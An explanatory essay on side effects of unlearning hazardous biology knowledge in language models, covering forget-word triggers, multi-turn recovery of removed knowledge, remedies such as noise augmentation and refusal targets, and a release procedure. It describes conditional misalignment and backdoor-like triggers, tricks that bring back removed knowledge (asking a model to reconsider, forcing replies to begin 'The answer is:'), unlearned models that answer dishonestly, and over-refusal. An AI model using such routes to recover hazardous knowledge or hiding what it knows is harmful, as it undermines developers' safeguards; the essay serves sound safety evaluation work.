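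Some cues would be very hard to guess. In another experiment, the training data contained answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, and a system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The prompt was meant to give the model an innocent reason for those answers, so that it would behave normally without the instruction. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the system prompt, but nearly all answers made the claim when it was present. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters produced the claim at a substantial rate. Another roleplaying instruction had no effect on models from some training runs but produced the claim up to 90% of the time in models from others.

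These experiments fine-tuned models that had not unlearned anything, so they bear on unlearning only by analogy. In both these experiments and unlearning, one set of examples trains the model to behave unusually and another trains it to behave normally. The model can fit both sets by learning any feature that distinguishes them. If the forget set consists of biology papers and the retain set of Wikipedia articles, that feature could be a technical term or the style of a scientific abstract. If it is the style, a harmless paper on soil chemistry might trigger the failure without containing any forget words.

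The analogy is limited because conditional misalignment produces harmful answers, while a forget word usually produces a wrong answer or gibberish. Harmful training examples may also teach a model a general character that it can apply to any subject, whereas pushing its activations on text about viruses towards a random vector doesn't. The failure rates in these experiments therefore don't carry over to unlearned models, but the results are still a good reason to test those models with prompts in the format and style of the forget set.

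### Failures that depend on the conversation

Most tests of unlearning use one question and score one answer. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether the results still hold in a conversation. They used gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. A program then sent each model several questions and told it whether each answer was right, giving the correct answer when it was wrong. They scored only the answer to a final question.

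The table shows accuracy when the final question came from MMLU and the earlier ones were multiple-choice.

| Accuracy on MMLU (%) | No earlier conversation | After sociology questions | After hazardous biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 57.4 | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 55.2 | 60.9 | 23.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, base | 55.2 | 56.3 | 55.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 54.3 | 55.4 | 25.3 |

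Both RMU models would pass a single-question test, since they score within about two points of their base models. After a conversation about the removed subject, they do no better than guessing on everything else. The base models don't show this drop, so the length of the conversation isn't the cause. Turning the biology questions into open-ended ones made almost no difference.

The Llama model with RMU applied scored exactly 22.95% after both versions of the biology conversation. Identical scores across thousands of questions suggest that the model was always answering with the same letter, although Pan and Wang don't report this. If so, the conversation had stopped the model's answers from depending on the questions.

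The earlier questions were about hazardous knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after a harmless conversation that mentions viruses. The history also included the model's own answers, and a run of wrong answers may have added to the effect. A developer can test the harmless case by asking about a topic such as vaccination schedules and then about tax.

Pan and Wang also gave the models a second chance at WMDP biology questions. In one test, they asked a model to reconsider without saying whether its answer was right. In another, they told it its answer was wrong and removed that option, so a random guess would be right one time in three.

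| Llama-3-8B on WMDP biology (%) | First answer right | Right after reconsidering | Second try right, wrong option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 |
| NPO + KL | 25.0 | 51.1 | 59.9 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 33.3 |

The knowledge appeared to be gone from the NPO model, yet asking the model to reconsider doubled its score. That request contains no information about the answer, so much of the knowledge must have survived. The effect was weaker on Zephyr-7B, where the score with the same method rose from 26.0% to 35.7%. In the last column, the NPO model scores higher than the base model only because the base model got most of the easier questions right the first time, which left it with mainly hard ones.

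These NPO models are poor examples of what a developer would release. The one in the table scored 28.4% on MMLU, close to guessing, whereas Dang and colleagues kept their Zephyr-7B NPO models above 55%. The experiment is good evidence that a low score doesn't prove erasure, but weaker evidence of how a carefully tuned NPO model would behave in conversation.

RMU looks more robust here partly because the model rarely changes its answers when corrected. When Pan and Wang told the base Llama model that an answer was wrong, it changed the answer 99.8% of the time, while the RMU model did so only 17.6% of the time. Stronger unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO also made models less likely to change their answers. This may not matter for questions about hazardous biology, but on harmless questions from a nearby subject, which Pan and Wang didn't test, it would leave users unable to correct a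 mistake.

### Searching for triggers with the forget set in hand

Someone looking for a planted backdoor usually has little besides the model. The developer of an unlearned model also has the base model, a record of the training, and the forget set, which is a source of possible triggers. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished model has none of these, and is in a position much closer to that of the customer in *BadNets*. Evaluators should therefore ask for the forget set, or at least a list of its most characteristic terms.

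Dang and colleagues point out that a company serving a model can inspect and change every parameter but doesn't know what its users will ask. Some will use forget words, while others will ask about the same ideas in different terms. A tester who tries "SARS-CoV-2" may miss "the virus behind the 2020 lockdowns", "respiratory pathogen" or the same name in another language.

Combinations of terms are even harder to test. Two terms that are harmless separately may together resemble a forget-set document closely enough to disturb the model. A list of 500 terms contains 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. Nobody can grade that many answers, but sampling helps. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs cause no failures, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of all pairs, or roughly 125, cause one. This result applies only to those terms in that type of question, not to terms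 combined with a format or an earlier conversation.

Ko and colleagues showed that generated probes can find failures that no list would include. But if a search finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how good the search was. It helps to run the search first on a model with a known trigger, because if it misses that trigger, finding nothing in another model is weak evidence that the model has no problems.

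### Looking inside the model

A wrong answer appears only when a disturbance is large enough to change the output. Representations can reveal smaller disturbances, and measuring them requires no grading. For a prompt *x*, a tester can run both models and calculate

*s*(*x*) = ‖**z**_unlearned(*x*) − **z**_base(*x*)‖ / ‖**z**_base(*x*)‖,

the distance that unlearning has moved the representation, relative to its original length. With RMU, the developer also knows the target vector and can measure how far each prompt has moved towards it. Arditi found that activations became much larger when an RMU model received questions about the removed subject. If a harmless prompt produces the same jump, it deserves a closer look.

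This makes it practical to screen far more prompts than anyone could grade. A company could calculate *s* for a million past queries, grade the thousand with the highest values, and grade another thousand chosen at random from the rest. It needs the random group as a baseline. If that group contains nearly as many failures as the high-scoring group, *s* isn't a useful guide for that model.

Inspecting a model's representations may not reliably reveal side effects. A large shift in a prompt's representation can leave the answer unchanged, while a small one can make the model fail a question that it only just got right. NPO and training towards "I don't know" have no target vector to look for. How close a prompt's representation is to the training data helps predict where behaviour will change, but there are many exceptions. Inspection also covers only the prompts that someone runs, so it reduces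 the work of searching but doesn't guarantee that the search is complete.

Barez and colleagues consider activation tracking and interpretability tools promising, but say nobody has yet turned them into a practical and affordable standard. They also want models that predict, before anyone makes a change, how it will spread through a network. For now, inspection is best used to choose prompts for behavioural tests, and evaluators should use the results of those tests to judge whether something is wrong.

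### From small models to large ones

Most of the evidence on side effects comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters, such as Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Pan and Wang caution that models of other sizes, or with different training, may behave differently. Results vary a good deal even among small models. With the same RMU settings, two closely related 7B models scored 20 points apart on questions containing "SARS-CoV-2".

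It isn't clear whether larger models would do better or worse. A larger model may be able to separate hazardous text from harmless text more precisely, which would reduce the damage to neighbouring subjects. The remaining triggers would be narrower and harder to find. A larger model also knows more and combines facts better, which makes it more likely to rebuild a capability from harmless facts. No study described here has tested the same removal across a wide range of model sizes, so these are reasonable guesses.

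Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, so behaviour that depends on a cue isn't limited to small models, at least after fine-tuning. The strength of the effect varied, and the experiment on code for a class barely affected GPT-4o. Training a model on its own answers instead of another model's greatly reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

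Small-model studies are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often a large model will fail. The basic cause of the side effects is the same at any size, since the unlearning loss never directly constrains the model's behaviour on text outside the forget and retain sets. Developers of larger models should therefore expect the same kinds of side effect until tests show otherwise. They need to measure failure rates on their own model, and find the best layer for RMU and the size of its target vector again.

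## Reducing the side effects and deciding whether to release the model

When tests reveal triggers or knowledge holes, a developer can repeat the unlearning with changes meant to prevent them, or use other means to keep the hazardous subject from users. Every remedy has drawbacks, and some weaken the unlearning itself, so the developer has to run all the tests again on a repaired model.

### Random Noise Augmentation

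Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) is aimed directly at failures caused by forget words. Dang and colleagues, who proposed RNA in 2025, add noise to the representations that the retain loss takes from the frozen copy of the base model:

1. Run a batch of retain-set text through the frozen copy.
2. At one layer (layer 7 in the main experiments), draw a random vector **δ** with mean zero and variance *ν* in every direction, and add it to the text's representation.
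3. Let the later layers process the noisy representation as usual.
4. Use the result as the target in the retain loss. RMU uses the noisy representation itself, while NPO and DPO use the predictions that follow from it.
5. Leave the forget loss as it was, update the model, and draw new noise for the next batch.

For RMU, the retain loss becomes

*α*_r · E‖**z**_r − (**z**_r,base + **δ**)‖².

The method needs no extra passes through the model, and the finished model runs without noise. Dang and colleagues reason that training with slightly varied targets makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those from forget words.

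That explanation is incomplete for RMU. The noise averages to zero, so on average it only adds a constant to the ordinary retain loss, which leaves the best possible solution unchanged. Any benefit must come from the randomness of the individual training steps, which may lead to a less sensitive solution. With NPO and DPO, the later layers distort the noise, so it also changes the average target.

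### How much accuracy the noise recovers

Dang and colleagues measure recovery as the share of lost accuracy that RNA restores on MMLU questions containing "SARS-CoV-2":

recovery = (accuracy with RNA − accuracy without) / (base accuracy − accuracy without) × 100.

The base model, Zephyr-7B, scored 59.8% on these questions and 54.4% on WMDP.

| Method | Altered MMLU (%) | Published recovery (%) | WMDP (%) |
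|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3 → 52.3 | 34.2 | 28.2 → 29.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 43.3 → 56.6 | 81.7 | 28.6 → 30.0 |
| RSV | 48.8 → 56.4 | 83.2 | 28.4 → 29.6 |
| NPO + KL | 29.4 → 48.0 | 60.9 | 27.2 → 27.7 |
| NPO + MSE | 43.2 → 46.3 | 18.5 | 26.2 → 28.8 |
| DPO + KL | 40.8 → 47.1 | 32.9 | 27.1 → 28.2 |
| DPO + MSE | 24.9 → 56.0 | 91.4 | 25.9 → 29.2 |
| SimNPO + KL | 33.3 → 41.9 | 32.3 | 26.8 → 27.6 |
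| SimNPO + MSE | 31.2 → 52.5 | 74.2 | 27.1 → 28.7 |

The average recovery is 66.3% for the representation methods and 51.7% for the preference methods. However, the accuracies in the table imply about 63% for the representation methods, because they give 40% for RMU and 69% for RSV. All nine models improved, but recovery ranged from 18.5% to 91.4%, so a developer can't assume a typical gain.

The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because Dang and colleagues tried at least ten noise levels for each method and reported the best. They don't describe using separate questions to choose the level.

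Two ordinary training techniques did less well than RNA overall. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, beat RNA on SimNPO with KL (45.4% against 41.9%) but made some other models worse. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a representation during training, raised NPO with MSE to 58.7% on the altered questions, but that model also scored 51.9% on WMDP, which means it had hardly unlearned anything.

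RNA has a milder version of this problem. On Llama-3-8B with NPO and KL, it raised accuracy on the altered questions from 26.2% to 47.3% and on College Biology from 30.5% to 55.5%, but the WMDP score also rose from 27.9% to 33.2%, so some of the recovery may come from weaker unlearning. A developer could check this by unlearning less strongly without noise until the WMDP score matches that of the RNA model, then comparing the two models on harmless questions.

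RNA had little effect on scores in eight other tests, which covered truthfulness, toxicity, common sense, science and reading. Of the 72 changes (nine methods on eight tests), 58 were smaller than one point and the largest was 2.6 points. However, scores fell for seven of the nine methods on TruthfulQA and for eight of the nine on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful statements. Each fall is small enough to be chance, but together they are a good reason to repeat the honesty tests after applying RNA.

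RNA doesn't always help with longer triggers. With two-word phrases from the forget set, it raised the score of DPO with MSE from 27.4% to 52.0%, but RMU's score fell from 52.7% to 52.1%. For RMU, better results on "SARS-CoV-2" are therefore not evidence that phrases are safe too.

### What the theorem guarantees

Dang and colleagues support RNA with a theorem about how a forget word changes the loss on the right answer. Let Δ*J*_u be this change in the ordinary unlearned model and Δ*J*_RNA the change in a model trained with noise. They say that the RNA model rejects the forget word's effect if Δ*J*_RNA/Δ*J*_u ≤ 0, meaning that the word no longer pushes the loss in the same direction. For small disturbances,

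Δ*J*_u ≈ **h** · **ε**

Δ*J*_RNA ≈ **h** · **ε** + **h**′ · **δ**₁ − **h** · **δ**₂.

Here **ε** is the forget word's disturbance, with variance *η*, and **δ**₁ and **δ**₂ are independent noise with variance *ν*. The vectors **h** and **h**′ are the gradients of the loss without and with the forget word. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution, which gives

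P(rejection) ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan[√(*η*/*ν*) / (1 + *g*)],

where *g* = ‖**h**′‖/‖**h**‖.

The formula contains a slip. The proof gives the noise terms a variance of *ν*(‖**h**′‖² + ‖**h**‖²), so 1 + *g* should be √(1 + *g*²). The correction lowers the probabilities slightly:

| Added noise, with *g* = 1 | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| *ν* = *η* | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| *ν* = 4*η* | 0.42 | 0.39 |
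| *ν* = 100*η* | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Neither version can exceed one half. The probability approaches that limit because heavy added noise outweighs the forget word's effect, making the change nearly equally likely to go in either direction. Under the same equations, Δ*J*_RNA is more variable than Δ*J*_u, with three times the variance when *ν* = *η* and *g* = 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that forget words do less harm after RNA.

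Its assumptions are also doubtful, so the case for RNA has to rest on the experiments. One assumption is that the finished model adds fresh noise to each question, but the noise is present only during training. Another is that the noise is small, but at the level chosen for RMU on Zephyr-7B (*ν* = 0.03), a noise vector with 4,096 entries has a typical length of about 11, longer than the RMU target of 6.5. Also, if the forget word lowers the loss in the ordinary model, "rejection" means that it raises the loss in the RNA model.

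### Costs of the noise

The theorem's probability keeps rising as *ν* increases, but in the experiments accuracy on the altered questions rose at first and then fell. Dang and colleagues see this as agreeing with the theorem's upper limit, although an upper limit would explain a plateau better than a decline. The best value of *ν* also varied widely. For NPO with KL, it was 0.003 on Mistral-7B and 0.06 on Llama-3-8B. Testing each value requires another training run, which would be expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

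RNA also makes forgetting easier to reverse. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on hazardous text, those trained with RNA regained the removed knowledge faster. They also generally regained more of it after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text. The researchers suspect that a model less sensitive to small disturbances is easier to retrain. This is a strong reason against using RNA on a model whose parameters will be published.

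### Smaller targets and earlier layers

A gentler form of unlearning takes no extra compute to train. With RMU, a developer can lower *c*, the length of the target vector, or apply the loss at an earlier layer, but the model may then retain too much of the knowledge it was meant to lose.

Dang and colleagues' experiment with BBC news articles shows that the usable range can be narrow. The scores measure how much the RMU model's answers overlap with the correct ones at several values of *c*, and the last two columns give the results with added noise (*ν* = 0.003).

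| *c* | Forgotten articles | Retained articles | Forgotten, with RNA | Retained, with RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.2 | 64.2 | – | – |
| 100 | 65.5 | 55.0 | 66.1 | 55.8 |
| 130 | 56.2 | 49.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| 140 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| 150 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 53.9 | 51.0 |

None of these settings makes the model forget one set of articles while remembering the other. At *c* = 150, RNA restores much of the retained knowledge but also brings back the forgotten knowledge. The retain set was Wikitext, which had no news articles to help protect the retained ones, and a retain set closer to those articles might have worked better. When a model loses forgotten and retained knowledge together like this, adjusting *c* or adding noise won't solve the problem.

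### Targets that lead to coherent replies

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, try to replace RMU's gibberish with a sensible statement that the model can't answer. They start with reference prompts that already produce such a reply. These can be harmful requests that the model refuses, or questions about things that don't exist, such as imaginary countries. They then calculate

**r** = average activation on reference prompts − average activation on the forget set.

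The target for each forget-set text is its own activation plus **r**, while retain-set activations should stay the same. Training changes only one weight matrix in one layer, so it takes little compute. To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues compare the model's replies with sample sentences, looking for replies close in meaning to "I don't have access to this information" and far from irrelevant reasons, such as a claim that the question is dangerous.

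In one example, models were asked for the date of a contract between two invented companies. After unlearning with NPO, the model made up a date. After DPO, it said it wasn't sure what the user was asking. After LUNAR, it replied that it could not determine the date of the contract, and named both companies. A model retrained without the contract also made up a date, so the LUNAR reply is less like the retrained model's, though more useful.

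Shen and colleagues report that their method scores 2.9 to 11.7 times better than existing methods on a measure that combines forgetting and retention. They used invented contracts, the fictional authors in TOFU and some common facts, all of which are much easier to separate from other knowledge than hazardous biology is. The method also risks over-refusal, as the refusal vector did on Llama-3-8B. A forget word may still act as a trigger, but produce a polite refusal instead of gibberish.

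ReVa, which adds training towards a refusal vector after RMU, has a similar aim. *Unlearners Can Lie*, which proposes it, also tests nine existing methods, none of which meets all its standards for honesty. Some of its measures would make good release tests. One asks each forget-set question, then asks again if the model refuses. The result is

refusal after two rounds = share refused at first × share of those refused again.

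If a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and still refuses 48 of those 80 when asked again, it scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. ReVa scores nearly twice as high on this measure as the next best method. The repeated question is mild, so a high score doesn't mean that the model would withstand a determined attacker.

Another test adds "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, then replaces it with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. A model that picks the fifth option both times isn't admitting ignorance. Some models treated with gradient ascent did this, and their preference for the option dropped towards chance when the researchers shuffled the options.

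### Training without the forgotten answer

Partial Model Collapse, the method that Scholten and colleagues propose as an alternative to NPO, trains the model on a preferred answer from several that it generates itself. Each answer *x* gets a reward,

*R*(*x*) = 1 − overlap between *x* and the base model's answer,

and the program picks one answer with a probability proportional to e^(*R*/*τ*), where *τ* is a number the developer sets. The model then trains on the chosen answer and on the retain set, and the process repeats. With *τ* = 0.1 and rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the program would pick the third answer about 98% of the time. Over many rounds, the model's answers move away from the original one.

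The base model's answer usually contains the information the developer wants to remove, so the method still uses that information for scoring. Scholten and colleagues prove that the average reward approaches its maximum if the model initially has some chance of giving a top-scoring answer. The proof doesn't account for approximation errors, and a high reward shows only that the answer has changed.

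In experiments on TOFU, the method balanced forgetting and retention better than six alternatives. Models trained with it also leaked less when the researchers forced each reply to begin with "The answer is:", a trick that bypassed training to answer "I don't know". The method takes extra computing time because the model has to generate new answers throughout training. Trained models also tended to produce invented facts, gibberish or generic refusals, and the simple reward doesn't favour any one of these over the others. A developer could add a penalty for the first two. Scholten and colleagues leave resistance to relearning for future work, so the method is more promising for avoiding side effects than for protecting published parameters.

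### Filtering hazardous text before pretraining

Developers who haven't trained the model yet can leave hazardous documents out of its pretraining data, the large body of text it first learns from. This approach uses no forget loss or target vector, so forget words can't become linked to a disturbance the way they do with RMU.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering training data made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best methods applied after training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 books. This is much stronger protection than current unlearning provides, but a well-funded group could still overcome it. The paper notes that the risk from published models depends partly on the resources and goals of outsiders, which a developer can't control. It also finds that filtering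 works well alongside safeguards added after training, and suggests that filtering may help with models whose parameters stay private.

Filtering also has side effects. A filter that discards virology papers also discards the harmless facts in them, so the model may have gaps much like knowledge holes. These gaps are harder to measure because the developer has no unfiltered base model for comparison unless they train one. Correcting a mistake in the filter is also expensive because it requires another round of pretraining. A filtered model may still be able to use hazardous information that someone pastes into the prompt.

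### A release procedure

1. **Set the limits before unlearning.** Write down the highest acceptable WMDP score and the largest acceptable loss on each kind of harmless question and behaviour. Apply each limit to the pessimistic end of the margin of error. A measured drop of 3 points, give or take 2.5, doesn't meet a limit of 5.
2. **Prepare the comparison models.** One is the base model. If the method uses a chosen target, such as a refusal vector, another should use a random target of the same length. This control works for methods that add a vector. When Dang and colleagues removed a direction instead in *Beyond forgetting*, the version with a random direction still scored 50.2% on WMDP, so it had hardly unlearned anything and was a poor control. For RMU, use a second random vector, and for NPO or DPO, a second training run.
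3. **Run all the tests on every model.** These should cover forget words, lost knowledge, general behaviour and conversations about the removed subject, in each language that the product supports. Use enough questions to detect a failure as large as the limit.
4. **Repair one problem at a time.** RNA or a smaller target may help with forget words, a coherent target with gibberish, and retain data from the affected domains with lost refusals. Changing several things at once makes it hard to trace any new problem.
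5. **Rerun every test with new questions.** The old questions helped to choose the repair, so the model will tend to do better on them. Keep one set that nobody uses until the final version is ready.
6. **Document the work.** Record the forget set, retain set, target vector, layer, noise level, random seed and exact test prompts, along with all results. If the forget set is too dangerous to share, give evaluators its sources and a list of its most characteristic harmless terms. Any later fine-tuning means testing again.

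In the invented example below, the figures already include the margin of error.

| Test | Limit | Unlearned model | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP score | 30% | 28% | 33% |
| Drop on harmless questions with forget words | 5 points | 16 points | 4 points |
| Drop in refusals of harmful requests | 3 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| Rise in refusals of harmless requests | 2 points | 1 point | 1 point |

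The repair fixed the trigger but made the knowledge removal less effective, so the model isn't fit for release with or without the repair. Without a written limit, people might be tempted to accept 33% as close enough.

Some failures should rule out a release even if the model's average scores are good. One is that the model refuses fewer harmful requests and the repair can't reverse this, since it may then be more dangerous than before its knowledge was removed. Another is that removed knowledge returns when a user simply asks the model to reconsider. A third is that the model gives confident wrong answers on safety matters, such as wrong advice about infections from a model meant for hospitals. A developer should also reject a model if its results vary greatly between training runs and nobody has tested the exact version intended for release.

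An external filter, such as a detector for hazardous questions, is often the better choice for a service that keeps the model's parameters private. It leaves the model unchanged, and the developer can correct the filter without retraining the model. This matters most when users work close to the removed subject, as doctors and security engineers do. The filter will still block some harmless questions. Unlearning can serve as a second layer of protection if the model passes the tests.

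An external filter gives no protection once the parameters are public, because anyone can run the model without it. Filtering the pretraining data is then the best-supported option. If the model already exists and contains the hazardous knowledge, the developer can train a new one on filtered data or keep the parameters private.
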